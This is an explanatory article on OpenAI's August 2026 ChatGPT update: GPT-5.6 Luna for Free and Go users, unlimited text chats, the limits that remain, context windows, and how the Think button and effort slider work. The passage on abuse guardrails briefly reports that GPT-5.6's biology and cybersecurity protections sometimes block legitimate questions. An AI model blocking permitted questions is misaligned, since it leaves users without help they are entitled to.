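# OpenAI's August 2026 ChatGPT update: unlimited text chats on GPT-5.6 Luna for free users

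## What did ChatGPT's plans offer before August 2026?

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, used by hundreds of millions of people. It replies to typed questions and requests, and can also search the web, read files, make pictures and talk aloud. The basic service is free, and paid subscriptions offer higher limits and stronger models. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced a new default model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna, along with unlimited text chats (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) extend the same terms to Go, the cheapest subscription. Before the update, free users could send a limited number of messages to the better model, and were switched to a weaker one when they reached the limit.

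### Models, tokens and reasoning effort

A model is the trained program that produces the replies. ChatGPT is the product around it. OpenAI can put a new model in the same app, as it did several times in the first half of 2026.

Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the user's latest message, the conversation so far, OpenAI's standing instructions, any memories from earlier chats, the model's reasoning and its reply. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed a 27,000-token window for the everyday model on the free plan, with room for only about 12 pages of user input. At 500 words a page, that is about 6,000 words, while the whole window would hold about 20,000. A help page from the same period, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, listed 16,000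 tokens for the free plan. Neither page explains the difference, so the free window is best taken as somewhere between 16,000 and 27,000 tokens.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train some models to work through a problem before they answer. These models write out a long internal chain of thought, in which they can try one approach, catch a mistake and try another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model family's safety and capability tests, defines reasoning effort as the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem. More effort often gives a better answer, but it takes longer and, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), makes subscribers reach their usage limits sooner.

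Before the GPT-5.6 models arrived, ChatGPT offered GPT-5.5 Instant for quick answers to everyday questions and GPT-5.5 Thinking, which reasoned before answering and took longer. The app could switch from Instant to Thinking automatically when a request looked complex.

### The four personal plans

Besides its versions for companies and schools, ChatGPT had four plans in mid-2026: Free, Go, Plus and Pro. In the United States, Go cost $8 a month, Plus cost $20, and Pro cost $100 or $200, depending on how much use the subscriber wanted.

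Go is the newest of the four plans. OpenAI launched it in India in August 2025, expanded it to 170 more countries, and in January 2026 made it available everywhere ChatGPT operates, with local prices in some markets. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) described Go as a plan for people who wanted to use the everyday model more, with ten times the free plan's messages, file uploads and image creation, and a longer memory. Plus was for work that needs deeper reasoning, such as research or data analysis, and included the Thinking models and some older models. Pro added OpenAI's strongest model and the largest context window. The announcement also said that OpenAI would soon test ads on Free and Go in the US, and that Plus and Pro would remain ad-free.

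Pro had a single price at that point, $200. The $100 version came later in 2026, after complaints from developers and other heavy users that nothing stood between $20 and $200, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*. Both versions have the same core features. What differs is the allowance, which OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* put at five times that of Plus for $100 and twenty times for $200. (A later edition of *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* adds a third version, at $500.)

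A user's plan settles only part of what that user gets, because ChatGPT has three parts with different rules:

- Chat is the familiar back-and-forth conversation.
- Work is an agent, a system that carries out a longer task in many steps. It might gather material from a user's connected apps and files and turn it into a report or a spreadsheet.
- Codex is an agent for writing software.

OpenAI launched Work on 9 July 2026, together with a desktop app that includes Chat, Work and Codex. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that Work went first to the Mac and Windows apps, for every plan. OpenAI did not initially offer it to Free and Go users on the web or on phones. The August announcement changed Chat and left Work and Codex as they were.

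### How the message cap worked

Under the old cap, users could send a limited number of messages to the main model within a period of several hours. After reaching the limit, they could continue the conversation, but a smaller "mini" model wrote the replies until the limit reset.

On 6 July 2026, a month before OpenAI removed the message cap, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini replaced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini as the fallback model. Users could not select it from the model menu and got it only after running out of messages. OpenAI said it was better than its predecessor at following a user's intent as a conversation developed, with fewer factual issues and less repetition.

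OpenAI's help page and pricing page give these terms for GPT-5.5 in Chat:

| Plan | US price per month | Messages to GPT-5.5 | Choosing Thinking by hand | Context window, Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited within a 5-hour window; no number | Not available | 16,000 or 27,000 tokens |
| Go | $8 | 160 every 3 hours | 10 messages every 5 hours | No figure |
| Plus | $20 | 160 every 3 hours | Yes; no figure | 32,000 tokens |
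| Pro | $100 or $200 | "Unlimited", with guardrails; some models have allowances of their own | Yes; no figure | 128,000 tokens |

A limit of 160 messages in three hours allows about one every 68 seconds without a break, so it hardly restricts most people who type their own messages. The Go plan's limit of ten Thinking messages was tighter, although ChatGPT's automatic switches to Thinking did not count toward it.

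The Free row has no number. OpenAI wrote only that the limits "can be dynamic" and may vary with the market, the condition of its systems, its safeguards against abuse and the person's own usage. Two free users could therefore have had different limits at the same time, and neither could have looked theirs up on the help page. Without a published number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out exactly how many extra messages the August change gave a free user.

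Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free service, reports that OpenAI appears to have replaced the five-hour window some time in July with a single weekly limit, which users can check in their settings. OpenAI's release notes for July list no such change to Chat. The guide also covers Work and Codex, and the weekly limit may apply mainly to those, but the wording is unclear.

Pro's "unlimited" access also had conditions. Subscribers were not allowed to extract data automatically, share an account or resell access, and OpenAI reserved the right to restrict usage temporarily when its guardrails detected a possible breach. Subscribers who thought a restriction was a mistake could appeal to the support team. OpenAI was also inconsistent about which model was unlimited, promising "GPT-5" on its Pro help page and GPT-5.3 on its pricing page when the default was already GPT-5.5.

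Go has a similar history. In January 2026 OpenAI told Go subscribers that they could keep chatting "with no limits on GPT‑5.2 Instant" and, in the same sentence, promised them ten times the free plan's messages. The two promises seem inconsistent, since ten times a limited number is still limited. By mid-2026 the help page listed a limit of 160 messages every three hours for Go, the same as for Plus. For Go subscribers, the August promise of unlimited text partly restored an earlier one.

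### Free access from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 Instant

ChatGPT's free plan began offering limited access to a stronger model, with a weaker one as a fallback, in spring 2024. On 13 May, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, then its flagship model, in its *Spring Update* (2024) and opened it to free users along with tools that included file uploads and data analysis. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT free just got a huge upgrade*, free users got about 10 messages at a time before ChatGPT switched back to the much older GPT-3.5.

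Accounts of the GPT-4o cap differ. An Android Authority article published after GPT-5 came out put it at 25 to 50 messages every three hours for free users, compared with 80 for Plus users. The figure of 10 describes the launch, and the higher one may describe a later period, since the article notes that OpenAI often revised the limits on its older models.

The numbers are firmer for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, because OpenAI published them in a support document. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* reported that free users got 10 messages every five hours before switching to GPT-5 mini, plus one message a day to the Thinking version. A free user in the middle of a task could have used all 10 in a few minutes and then had only the mini model for most of the five hours. Plus began at 80 messages every three hours. OpenAI soon doubled that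 to 160, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5 doubles usage limits and adds smarter features* reported, and left the free allowance at 10.

Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), a comparison that drew on OpenAI's help pages, still listed a limit of 10 messages every five hours for free users in March 2026, when the everyday model was GPT-5.3 Instant. It also listed one Thinking message a day, three images a day and three file uploads every 24 hours. If these figures are correct, the free plan's model had improved more than once since the previous summer, but its message limit had not changed.

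GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that Luna replaced in August, became the default for free and paying users on 5 May 2026 (OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). On 9 June OpenAI began to let it use past chats to personalise replies for free users, though it drew on fewer past chats than it did for subscribers. An update on 24 June made it better at keeping track of context over several turns and at meeting every condition in a complicated request. A comparison between Luna and "GPT-5.5 Instant" could therefore be with the May model or the somewhat better one of late June. During this period, OpenAI's help page described the free allowance as dynamic and gave no figure for it.

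### The GPT-5.6 models

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released a preview of its next generation of models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It had planned a wider release, but the US government, which had seen the plans and the models' capabilities in advance, asked it to begin with a limited preview. OpenAI told the government who was taking part. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted this arrangement as a short-term step but objected to it as a lasting practice because it "keeps the best tools from users". The general release followed on 9 July. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration.

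GPT-5.6 also introduced a new naming scheme, in which the number marks the generation and a second name marks the size, so that OpenAI can update one size without changing the others. Sol is the largest and most capable. Terra is the middle size, which OpenAI presented as roughly matching GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Luna is the fastest and cheapest, and developers pay a fifth of Sol's price per token to use it.

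How far apart the three are depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure that spans coding, scientific reasoning and work as an agent:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.2 | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.8 | 46.9% |

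Luna scores below GPT-5.5 on the index and above it on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Its clearest weakness is very long input. On a test of finding details in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%, though no free conversation comes close to that length. These results are a poor guide to what a free user would notice. The table uses the reasoning version of GPT-5.5, which free users could not select, while the quicker Instant version answered most of their questions. The scores are also for the July versions, before OpenAI retuned Sol and Luna for everyday conversation.

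Only some paying customers got the July release in Chat. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol when they chose medium effort or higher, and Pro subscribers could also choose Sol Pro, a version for the hardest tasks. Free and Go users got Terra, but only in Work and Codex. In Chat, they stayed on what Axios called "the older default model", with the old cap. Luna was not available in Chat on any plan. In July, only developers could choose it, along with users of the more expensive plans in Work and Codex.

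## What became unlimited for Free and Go users, and what did not?

GPT-5.6 Luna and unlimited text chats reached Free and Go users in stages. OpenAI announced the update on Thursday 6 August 2026, but that day only Plus and Pro subscribers got anything new, namely the retuned GPT-5.6 Sol and the thinking slider. OpenAI promised Free and Go users Luna within the week and unlimited text chats a week later.

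| Date in 2026 | Change on Free and Go |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI announces the update |
| By the end of that week | Luna replaces GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model |
| Week of 10 August | The cap on text messages ends, and the Think button starts to appear |
| 14 August | OpenAI lists Think on the web in its release notes |

The two middle rows show OpenAI's plan as of 6 August. If OpenAI followed it, some free users had the new model for a few days with the old message cap still in place.

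Think, the button that gives Luna more time for a harder question, took longer to reach web browsers than the last row suggests. The early November edition of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* listed it as available in the mobile app but still "rolling out on the web". By early December, the FAQ included directions for finding it in a desktop browser. Free users who could not find the button in a browser that autumn may not have received it yet.

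Luna became the default only on Free and Go, not for all users as TNW's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported. On Plus and Pro, OpenAI used the larger Sol model for both instant replies and deeper reasoning. OpenAI and MacRumors (2026) both dated the slider to 6 August, whereas TNW dated it to the following week. The "daily limit" in TNW's headline is also imprecise, since the old cap on text ran over a few hours.

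The change for people who use ChatGPT without an account is less clear. OpenAI made its promise to Free and Go users. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from November, tells signed-out visitors only one thing about GPT-5.6, which is that they cannot use Sol. People can also use ChatGPT in WhatsApp without an account. When OpenAI brought the WhatsApp version back to Europe in July, it said that usage limits applied and that linking an account would raise them. The August announcement did not mention WhatsApp.

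### What counts as a text chat

Unlimited use covers only prompts that contain nothing but text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, published on the day of the announcement. Adding a photo or a document to a question counts toward the upload allowance, which is still limited. Engadget also reported that free users can use the Think button as often as they like for text, but not for requests that involve files or other tools. The claim that Think is unlimited rests mainly on Engadget, since OpenAI's November help page said that thinking limits "depend on your plan" and gave no figure for Think.

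Removing the cap should also have ended the switch to a "mini" model, because that switch happened when users ran out of text messages.

Since 22 June, when a Free or Go user pastes more than 10,000 characters (about 1,700 words) into the message box, ChatGPT has turned the text into an attachment. OpenAI said this keeps a large paste from using up the whole context window, but did not say whether the attachment counts as a file upload. A user who wants to be sure of staying within plain text can click "Show in text field" to turn it back into an ordinary message, though the text will then take up space in the context window.

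Conversations with GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose such as practising a language, have a limit even when they contain only text. OpenAI's November FAQ included an image of a notice telling a free user that they had reached the daily limit for GPTs. The December version no longer describes the limit as daily, but users who reach it still have to wait until the time given in the message. Someone who chats mostly through a GPT could therefore run out of messages, even though they could ask the same questions without limit in an ordinary chat.

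Web search is probably unlimited. OpenAI lists it among the features of the free plan and has not named it among the tools with separate limits. But some of its lists of limited tools end with "other tools", which could include web search.

### The limits that stayed

OpenAI publishes very few numbers for the tools that still have limits. The December edition of its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists three with separate allowances: file and image uploads, image creation and data analysis. When a user reaches a limit, ChatGPT shows when they can try again, and OpenAI says the wait may vary from person to person.

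**File and image uploads.** OpenAI gives no official number for upload limits. The last outside figure, Zenken's three uploads every 24 hours, dates from March and may be out of date. Uploaded files stay in the user's Library, so a free user can use them in later chats without uploading them again. OpenAI gave the free Library 500 MB of storage in November and 512 MB in December. Free users cannot upload audio files, because OpenAI restricted audio uploads to paid subscriptions when it added them on 6 October.

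**Image generation.** OpenAI has not published the limit on images either. On 8 September it released a new version of its image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.5, which gives free users sharper detail and faster results, but it said the existing limits were unchanged.

OpenAI lists **data analysis** as a separate limit and gives no further details. An analysis often begins with an uploaded file, such as a spreadsheet, so one request may well also count against the upload limit.

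**Voice.** The published terms are clearest here, at least for Go. In July, OpenAI gave paying users a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, and free users a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. On 9 September it changed the daily allowances:

| Plan | Voice model from 9 September | Daily allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-Live-1 mini | No figure |
| Go | GPT-Live-1 mini | Up to 3 hours |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1 | Up to 3 hours |
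| Pro, $100 | GPT-Live-1 | Up to 15 hours |
| Pro, $200 | GPT-Live-1 | Unlimited |

This was partly a step down for Go subscribers, who lost the full GPT-Live-1 about a month after gaining unlimited text. OpenAI has since updated both voice models. It will retire the two older voice modes, Advanced and Standard, on 11 December 2026, according to the Filipino-language edition of its release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). Almost all voice users are already on the newer GPT-Live models. Live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced Voice until GPT-Live supports them.

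Engadget listed **deep research** among the features with limits on free accounts. With this tool, ChatGPT spends longer on a question, searches many sources and writes up the findings with citations. In September, OpenAI extended deep research to Work and Codex for Plus and the more expensive plans, but left the limits in Chat unchanged and did not restate them.

**Scheduled tasks** are requests that ChatGPT carries out later or repeats, such as a morning news summary. Since 25 August, free users can have three active tasks at a time, each running at most once a day. This is one of the few free-plan limits given as an exact number. Neither Free nor Go users can create tasks that start when something happens in another app, such as an email arriving.

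The Work and Codex agents kept their separate limits. Engadget reported that free accounts had limited use of both and could use Work only in the desktop app. OpenAI's November table of GPT-5.6 models listed Terra for Free and Go users in Codex, but no GPT-5.6 model for them in Work. OpenAI wrote on the same page that availability in Work and Codex had not changed. The table alone does not show whether Free and Go users still had Work then.

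Free and Go users get a larger GPT-5.6 model for writing software than for conversation. They have limited use of Terra in Codex and unlimited use of Luna in Chat. They cannot use Terra in Chat because OpenAI does not offer it in Chat's model menu.

### Is there a single weekly allowance?

If the single weekly limit in Engadget's August guide covered everything except text, a user who made many images early in the week might run out of file uploads before the week ended.

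OpenAI's own pages suggest that there are several allowances. When OpenAI changed the voice terms on 9 September, it said it was simplifying the daily limits, which implies that voice already had them. The GPT notice in the November FAQ also mentioned a daily limit. In December, OpenAI told users who had reached the limit for one tool to wait until "its limit resets", which would make little sense if all the tools shared one weekly total.

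One sentence in the November FAQ fits Engadget's account better. In it, OpenAI told users who had reached the limit for uploads, images or data analysis that they would have to wait before using "any of these tools". Taken literally, this means that reaching the image limit would also block uploads. It may only have been careless wording, and OpenAI replaced the sentence in the December edition. Even then, the sentence covers only three tools and does not mention a week.

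Engadget most likely took the allowance for Work and Codex to cover the whole account. OpenAI meters those two separately, and since 7 August it has shown some users their remaining Work usage in the sidebar. Free users can plan around their limits by checking the reset time ChatGPT shows for each tool.

### What the abuse guardrails forbid

OpenAI has attached a condition each time it has promised unlimited text chats. In August the chats were "subject to abuse guardrails", and in December they were subject to "safeguards against abuse". OpenAI has not explained on any of these pages what counts as abuse on a free account. The November help page only refers readers to the Terms of Use, the general contract every user accepts.

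The closest thing to a list of prohibited uses is OpenAI's list for Pro, which bans automated extraction, account sharing and resale. It is reasonable to expect the same rules on Free and Go, where the obvious abuse would be a program that sends thousands of prompts through a free account to avoid paying the developer price. This is an inference from the Pro terms, and OpenAI may look for other things.

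OpenAI also has not published the number of messages that would set off the guardrails. It could easily choose one that ordinary people never reach. Someone who sent a message every minute for 16 hours would send 960 in a day, while a program running several chats at once could send as many in minutes. But without a published number, very heavy users cannot know how close they are to setting off the guardrails.

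If a user's activity triggers the guardrails, OpenAI may temporarily restrict the account. OpenAI says ChatGPT will notify the user, but does not say how long a restriction lasts. Customer support does not reset usage limits on request, but it will investigate if a user believes OpenAI has miscounted their usage or if access has not returned by the stated time.

GPT-5.6 also has separate protections against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI admits that these sometimes block legitimate questions. A free user whose question about a virus is blocked has not necessarily broken any usage rule, and can keep chatting about other things.

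### Why one conversation can still fill up

Free users can send as many messages as they like, but each chat has to fit in the context window. When a chat fills it, ChatGPT shows a notice such as "Context window full" or "Chat memory full", and the user may be unable to send more messages in that chat.

There is no fixed number of messages at which this happens, because a few long exchanges can take up more room than many short ones. The two old free-plan figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, 16,000 and 27,000 tokens, give an idea of the scale. Suppose that OpenAI's instructions and the user's memories take up 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess:

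| Type of exchange | Tokens per exchange | Exchanges in 16,000 tokens | Exchanges in 27,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 75-word question and a 300-word reply | 500 | 28 | 50 |
| A 1,500-word draft and a rewritten version of the same length | 4,000 | 3 | 6 |

Someone asking short questions about a holiday could keep chatting for most of an evening, but someone pasting in a whole essay for each revision would fill the smaller context window on the fourth attempt. Using Think would also take up some of that space.

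The same calculation can't be done for Luna because OpenAI does not give the free plan's context limit in its FAQ or on its models page. Luna can handle far more than 27,000 tokens, since OpenAI tested the July version on texts of up to 512,000. So if free chats still fill up at close to the old sizes, the cause is OpenAI's context limit for the free plan. Engadget's August guide described the free context window as smaller than the paid one, which is consistent with the notice sometimes offering an upgrade as a way to continue in the same chat.

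Free users who fill up a chat can start a new one immediately without upgrading. Waiting would not help, since OpenAI gives no reset time for a full chat. They also do not need to delete saved memories or turn off the Memory feature, because the limit applies only to that conversation.

The notice sometimes includes an option to start a new chat with a summary of the old one. This can save a lot of retyping, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote. For a draft, OpenAI suggests pasting the passage that needs work into the new chat and telling ChatGPT where to pick up. The old chat stays readable, so the user can copy anything the summary left out.

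A new chat that begins with a summary can also fill up after a few messages. OpenAI then advises users to open another chat from the sidebar, without the summary, and send only the paragraph or question they need help with. If the notice appears after a single short message in a fresh chat, the problem is probably on OpenAI's side or in the browser. OpenAI tells users to check its status page for an outage, then try the same message in a private browser window.

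### Did Free and Go move to GPT-6 in October?

On 7 October 2026, two months after the update, OpenAI brought its next generation of models, GPT-6, to Chat. The release included Intelligent UI, a feature that lets ChatGPT mix text with pictures and interactive elements. For instance, someone asking how to divide a restaurant bill might get a working calculator in the reply. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking or searching, and add to the answer as it finds more.

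OpenAI wrote in its release notes that Plus and higher plans would start getting GPT-6 Sol that day, and that Free and Go would start getting GPT-6 Luna the next day. The press accepted this without question. On 8 October, Moon (2026) reported the release for Engadget in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, and *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*, in Tom's Guide, told free users they would get the feature starting that day.

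OpenAI's help pages contradict this. In early November, the FAQ for free users still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as their model. Later that month, OpenAI wrote on its page about GPT-6 and other models that GPT-6 was rolling out to "eligible paid accounts" and that Free and Go users received GPT-5.6 Luna. The early December FAQ also listed GPT-5.6 Luna.

GPT-5.6 Luna probably remained the default for Free and Go users, although the help pages that name it could be out of date. The November page still described Luna as "becoming" the default on those plans, more than three months after the August announcement. But OpenAI had revised that page since October, adding GPT-6 to the title, explaining how the new model worked on each paid plan, and mentioning GPT-6.2, a later version. Whoever made those changes would have had good reason to correct the model for Free and Go if it had changed. OpenAI also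 edited the free users' FAQ between November and December. It rewrote the directions for Think in the same paragraph that names the model, and left GPT-5.6 Luna in place.

GPT-5.6 Luna was probably still the default for most Free and Go users in early December 2026. OpenAI may have delayed the move to GPT-6 Luna, reversed it, or made it for only some accounts. Its release notes for the rest of October mention no delay or reversal, so the conflict remains unresolved. GPT-6 Luna certainly exists, since OpenAI had put it into Work and Codex in September.

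MacRumors reported that on 23 November OpenAI began giving Plus, Pro and business customers a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation. The release did not include Free and Go users.

In early December, OpenAI was still telling free users that they could send "unlimited everyday text messages", with the usual condition about abuse. Its August promise of "unlimited text chats" did not include the word "everyday", which OpenAI has not defined. OpenAI also warns in the FAQ that the default model and the limits can change over time.

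## How do the Think button and the thinking slider work?

Both controls set reasoning effort, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. Free and Go users can tap Think to switch GPT-5.6 Luna to a single higher effort level. Plus and Pro subscribers can choose among several levels with a slider, which ran on the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at launch.

### What the model does with the extra time

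Suppose someone wants to borrow $10,000 for three years and has two offers. Offer A charges 9% interest and no fee. Offer B charges 7% interest and a $400 upfront fee. The borrower asks ChatGPT which is cheaper.

A language model writes one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each. If it answers at once, its first words may already be the verdict, and the lower rate makes B look cheaper. With more reasoning effort, it writes out the working first:

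1. Offer A costs $318.00 a month, or about $11,448 over 36 months.
2. Offer B costs $308.77 a month, or about $11,116.
3. The fee brings B to about $11,516.
4. Offer A is therefore cheaper by about $68.

The model reads the lines it has already written as it writes the next one, so it never has to do the whole calculation at once. Writing out the steps in the answer itself can give some of the same benefit, so a quick reply may well get this sum right too.

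Reasoning tokens take time and computing, just as answer tokens do, and there are often far more of them. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared the costs of many models on seven tests. In the median run with reasoning switched on, reasoning tokens accounted for 94.7% of the cost. Raising the effort setting can make the reasoning longer. In *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average answer to a competition maths problem grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400 when its effort setting went from 25 to 100.

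An effort level does not set a fixed number of tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the different ways developers produce the levels. OpenAI trained its freely downloadable gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 stops reasoning when it reaches a budget, and Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 in training for exceeding one. In the paper's own tests, a higher level acted more like a multiplier than a ceiling. Luna did not reserve the extra effort for harder tasks. On coding tasks it could solve at every level, the highest level tested cost more than five times as much as the low level.

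### Which questions gain from more effort?

Extra effort helps most when a question has several steps and each depends on the one before. It can't reliably supply a fact that the model never learned. Wani and colleagues measured the benefit by dividing the percentage points of accuracy gained from reasoning by the increase in tokens, so a model that gains five points by using five times as many tokens scores 1. At medium effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 8.0 on AIME, an American maths competition for school students, but only 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

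Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 itself at five effort levels. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with ten attempts at each, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct:

| Effort level | Luna, AIME | Sol, AIME | Luna, GPQA | Sol, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 55.3 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
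| Low | 75.7 | 96.7 | 81.8 | 91.0 |
| Medium | 85.3 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| High | 94.7 | 99.7 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| Extra high | 96.7 | 99.7 | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The biggest gain by far comes from allowing any reasoning. Raising the effort from none to low added 50 points to Luna's AIME score and 18 to its GPQA score. As effort increased further, Luna kept improving for longer than Sol, which had little left to gain. Luna at extra high effort roughly matched Sol at low, so a smaller model can make up much of the difference by reasoning for longer.

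These results are for the July models that developers use, and the versions in Chat could behave differently. The scores are also imprecise because they come from only 30 AIME problems. Luna's 85.3 at medium has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Simple lookups gain less from extra thinking, at least on strong models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Raising the effort from lowest to highest improved GPT-5.5's score from 95.0% to 95.6%, and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0% to 84.3%. Luna is the smallest model in its family, so it may gain more from Think on easy questions than Sol's results suggest.

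Thinking can help a model recall facts, but it can also lead the model to make up answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking let models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, compared with less than 20% of facts they had not stored. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini's rate of made-up answers on short factual questions rose by more than 15% as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Across the models in that study, the extra errors came mostly from questions the models had previously declined to answer. A web search is therefore a better way than Think to find facts such as a shop's opening hours.

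High effort also doesn't help with some tasks that look demanding. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of arranging scattered information into a sensible structure, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high effort and its score fell by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error.

### Where the returns diminish

Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* lists Sol's results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at each effort level. Its score rose from 51 at low to 56 at medium, then only to 57 at high, 59 at extra high and 61 at max. The max score is about two points above the one OpenAI published in July, so the differences between levels are a better guide than the totals. Sol took about 88 hours to complete the test at high effort, 150 at extra high and 270 at max. At max, it thought for about 146 seconds before starting to answer.

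Harder puzzles can justify more thinking. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to work out the causes of a series of physical events, and counts an answer only if the whole series is right. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model, got 59.5% of the series right at low effort, 67.0% at medium and 74.0% at high. Each step up added about seven points but used more than two and a half times as many reasoning tokens as the level below. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse with more effort, falling from 21.5% at medium to 8.0% at high.

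A model that scores higher on average at a higher thinking level can still fail questions it got right at a lower one. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol from high to extra high on a set of 89 computer tasks, it solved five that it had failed before and failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task only once per level, so chance could explain the reversals. But a ChatGPT user also normally gets only one answer to a question, and cannot tell from it whether another level would have done better.

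### The Think button

The Think button raises Luna's reasoning by one level for Free and Go users and never switches them to Sol. Think is the same on both plans, so the $8 Go subscription buys higher limits on other features but no deeper reasoning.

In the mobile app, users open the "+" menu and select "Think harder", according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*. A picture in OpenAI's August announcement shows the button beside a dialog headed "Get smarter answers", which offers users the choice of turning on deeper reasoning or upgrading to Plus.

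If Think is unlimited for plain text, as Engadget reported, Go subscribers can use deeper reasoning far more often than the old limit of ten Thinking messages allowed. But the model is somewhat weaker, since the July version of Luna scored a few points below the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index.

How much Think improves Luna's answers depends on Luna's normal effort level in Chat and its level with Think on, and OpenAI has published neither. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the chat models, mentions only a "lowest" setting, which it compares to Instant. If Luna normally runs with no reasoning and Think raises it to medium, the July results suggest a gain of 60 points on AIME. If it normally runs at low, raising it to medium would add about 10. Everyday questions are much easier than AIME problems, so most users would see smaller gains in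 either case.

### The slider's levels

According to Android Authority, subscribers at launch opened the slider through a speedometer icon and dragged it between Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Business Today (2026) listed only the first four levels. Neither article distinguishes between Plus and Pro subscribers, but in July Pro was the only personal plan with access to Sol Pro, which probably explains why Business Today's list doesn't include the Pro level.

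By November, OpenAI's help page gave the levels for each plan:

| Plan | Instant | Medium and High | Extra High | Pro | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Yes, on Luna | No | No | No | Yes, on Luna |
| Plus | Yes | Yes | No | No | No; uses the slider |
| Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; uses the slider |

A Plus subscriber therefore had three levels to choose from. Plus did not have Extra High in November, but the launch reports don't show whether it ever did, so it is unclear whether OpenAI removed it.

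The models behind the slider also changed between August and November. In August, the levels from Instant to Extra High used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the top level used Sol Pro. In November, subscribers who had GPT-6 selected got GPT-6 Sol for the first four levels and GPT-6 Pro, which runs on a model named GPT-6 Astra, for the last. Those who had specifically chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. A level name such as High therefore refers to a different product depending on whether the subscriber is using GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

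In August, OpenAI used the same retuned Sol model from Instant to Extra High so that higher effort would feel like the model taking more time, rather than a switch to a different one.

OpenAI offers developers a similar scale, from none through low, medium, high and xhigh to max. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends starting at medium, using low where speed matters, and using the top levels only where tests show a gain. Pro mode is a separate setting that makes the model do more work before returning one final answer, and developers can combine it with any effort level. The slider shows Pro as the last point on the same line, which is simpler but hides the fact that pro mode is separate from effort.

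Chat subscribers also cannot run a smaller model at high effort, because OpenAI sets the model size by plan and lets them choose only the effort. In Work and Codex, where users can choose both, the machine-learning researcher Raschka counted 72 combinations of model, effort, speed and product. He noted that Luna at Extra High might beat Sol at Medium on coding for less money.

### When a thinking allowance runs out

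OpenAI limits how much subscribers can use the higher levels, but its November help page gives no numbers for Medium, High or Extra High. When subscribers reach a thinking limit, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". They can keep chatting with that model or wait for the reset.

The terms for the Pro level are more specific:

- On the $200 plan, GPT-6 Pro has a weekly limit. After that, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. A subscriber who wants more than that can select GPT-5.6 Sol and then Pro by hand, as long as its own daily allowance and a combined daily allowance still have something left.
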